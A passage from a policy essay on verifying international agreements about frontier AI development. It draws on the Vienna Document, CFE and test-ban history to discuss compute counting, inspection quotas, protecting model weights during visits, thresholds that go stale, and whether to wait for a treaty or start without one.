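The usual proposal is to count computing equipment. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising targets for verification, because the most advanced AI requires it. Chips are also much harder to move than files. To find hidden sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests combining inspections with infrared images, suppliers' records and checks of building plans for secret rooms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are.

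This answer holds for the period before a model exists. A check that discovers a training run after the company has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. Advance notice therefore matters more for AI than it did in Europe, where an army remained visible after the exercise had begun.

Chip counts are also becoming a less reliable measure of capability. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities without another training run when its owner lets it use more computing on each question. METR's work at Anthropic also attributed most of the recent acceleration there to AI assistance, not to growth in training computation. An arrangement based on 10²⁷ operations would give warning of progress from larger training runs, which is one important kind, but not of progress from other sources.

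### Three visits a year

In 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Other disagreements also held up the talks, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspection. Daley retells the episode to show that each number was a government's political judgment about how much doubt it could accept, and that no seismologist had produced either one.

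Three visits look few when a company can finish a large run in two months. In a group of ten states, the other nine would be competing for those visits. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) estimate in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons inspectors still work largely by rules from 1997.

A larger quota would help, as would a rule spreading visits over the year, which the Vienna Document lacks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further and make visits a secondary measure. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties almost always inspected each other, but 47 per cent of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties used an international organisation's inspectors. These organisations also relied on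 remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. For AI, the researchers propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud services, with visits when something looks wrong.

They also want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically because, in their reading of the record, states don't use formal challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. The Vienna Document dealt with this problem differently. In 1994 it made visits routine, so they no longer required an accusation. That solution costs less and needs no new organisation, but a routine visit in February would not detect a run that starts in April.

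Staffing such an organisation would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the existing nuclear and chemical agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies. A modest arrangement on the Stockholm model would be easier to staff, since counting racks and reading meters does not take a senior engineer, although judging whether the host had disguised its computing jobs would.

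### Trade secrets and model weights

An inspector could carry stolen model weights out in a pocket, since the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes and fit on a small drive. Theft is the most alarming risk of a visit but probably not the hardest to manage, because the host can search the team, forbid it to connect anything to the machines and escort it everywhere, as European hosts do.

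What inspectors learn by looking is harder to control. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access good enough to reassure a rival can also show it where to strike. The number of chips, their connections and their daily use could show a rival how fast a country can mobilise computing power and how a company organises its most valuable work. The risk grows as analysis improves, because a government can store the data from a harmless visit and have a stronger AI system study it years later. Daley expects a loop in which the host restricts access for fear of spying, the restrictions leave the other side with doubts, and the other side then demands more access.

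Proposals for breaking the loop would limit what inspectors see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI* (2025) suggests that trial inspections check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment only in the largest clusters, and perhaps only on randomly chosen racks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes special-purpose hardware in data centres and a jointly verified centre that could check claims without revealing the underlying data. According to the paper, this appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Daley wants the host to be able to confirm what the monitors collected and kept, but says that whether this could work against a hostile state is "conjecture".

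Governments could not install such equipment in the first hundred days. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. That substitution works for the visitor, but the host would have to expose the most in the early years, when trust is lowest. An arrangement meant to start quickly would therefore have to be limited to shallow visits, and the inspectors in the invented case would go home without seeing the record of jobs.

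### Thresholds that go stale

The Vienna Document is easy to amend in principle, but Russia has blocked new editions since 2016, and the thresholds for exercises date from 1992. A computing threshold for AI would become outdated much sooner if better methods keep halving the computing needed for a given result about every eight months.

The states could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start on a threshold that falls automatically. If it halved every eight months, a threshold of 10²⁷ operations would drop to 1.25 × 10²⁶ after two years, even if one state blocked every amendment. But 500,000 chips can complete a run of that smaller size in about a week, well before inspectors could arrive on the timetable of the invented case. Visits would therefore have to target sites rather than particular runs.

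A simpler rule would cover each country's five largest training runs, whatever their size. It could not become outdated in the same way, and no country would gain by keeping its runs just below a threshold. But a country with a small AI industry would have to report runs that interest no one. Both rules are inferences from the Vienna Document's problems, and neither would help if the states needed to monitor something other than training.

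### Leaving at little cost

A government that stopped complying with a politically binding AI monitoring arrangement would not break a treaty. Russia cited Covid-19 when it closed its territory to Vienna Document inspectors in 2022, as other states had before it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, numerous states had stopped hosting physical inspections since 2020, although they kept exchanging data electronically. An AI developer's government could always cite a security incident or a software upgrade as its reason for refusing inspections.

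Making the arrangement legally binding would probably not help much here, since Russia and the United States have both withdrawn from treaties. Daley proposes agreeing in advance on a scale of consequences, from extra inspections to the suspension of reciprocal market access. Governments could write such a scale into a political document, though the Stockholm negotiators did not. But governments would have to impose these consequences on a country whose chips or markets they depended on, and a promise to do so might not be very credible.

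This objection is more serious when a government is winning. Daley concedes that a state with a lead large enough to become permanent has no reason to warn its rival. It might join while the race was close and leave when it pulled ahead, which is when the rival would most want the information. A politically binding agreement would not prevent this, but the departure would at least be noticeable if forecasts and visits had been routine until then.

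### Warning is easier to support than limits

A government that hides a training run gains surprise if the rule only requires notice, but if the rule is a ban, it gains a model that its rival has agreed not to build. The rival therefore needs much more confidence in the checks before it accepts a ban, and three shallow visits a year could not provide that. So an arrangement of this form could probably support forecasts, warnings and some practice in inspection, but not hard limits on development.

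Voluntary measures of the first kind are not hard to agree on. Miotto notes that the OSCE's states adopted sixteen of them for cyber security between 2013 and 2016, including exchanges of information on doctrine and the reporting of vulnerabilities. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, sees a useful range of such measures for military AI while global talks on the subject are deadlocked. Testing monitoring methods also has some value before there are any rules to enforce. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the drafters of the 1996 test ban treaty later used its work.

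Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. They may be right, but a verifiable limit can still need a stronger legal basis than a political commitment. The president would need a statute to stop a private company from training a model, even if he had promised other governments to do so. A ban would require much more than a statute. The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, for example, would gather nearly all advanced AI chips into monitored sites.

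CFE-1A, the 1992 agreement on troop numbers, suggests that states might accept a generous, politically binding limit on AI, such as a promise not to conduct training runs larger than any now planned. Such a limit would restrain nobody at first. CFE Treaty inspectors could check compliance with CFE-1A, but AI has no treaty whose inspectors could do the same.

### Waiting for a treaty, or starting without one

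A treaty could give inspectors a legal right of entry and fund a permanent organisation. But AI development would continue while states ratified it, so even a treaty signed in good faith could end up regulating the previous generation of models. The CFE Treaty entered into force almost two years after it was signed. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then after a similar delay developers would need only about one-eighth as much, and models that a computing threshold was meant to cover could fall below it before the first inspection.

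Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends a more modest approach than either, "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries would work on safety side by side without a joint agreement. This would be the easiest to begin, but it would give neither government a right to question the other. States have that right under the Vienna Document and can use it even when inspectors cannot travel.

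An AI monitoring arrangement could start as a political commitment and become legally binding later, which might combine the advantages of both. But any interim arrangement can give people who wanted less a reason to stop, even if those who wanted more see it as a first step. The White House accord is a small domestic example. Its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", that Amodei called it only "a start", and that the presidential adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

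The Vienna Document never became a treaty. States made it stricter through later editions, and put their hard limits in separate treaties. An AI arrangement could set a date for a conference on converting it into a treaty, as the Helsinki Final Act set follow-up meetings, but this would guarantee only a discussion. It would help more to use the time before the conference to pass national laws on entry and develop verification equipment that both sides trust, since a treaty would need both anyway. Some work on the equipment has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods together, and warns that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Governments could do part of that testing during the first visits, at data centres they own.
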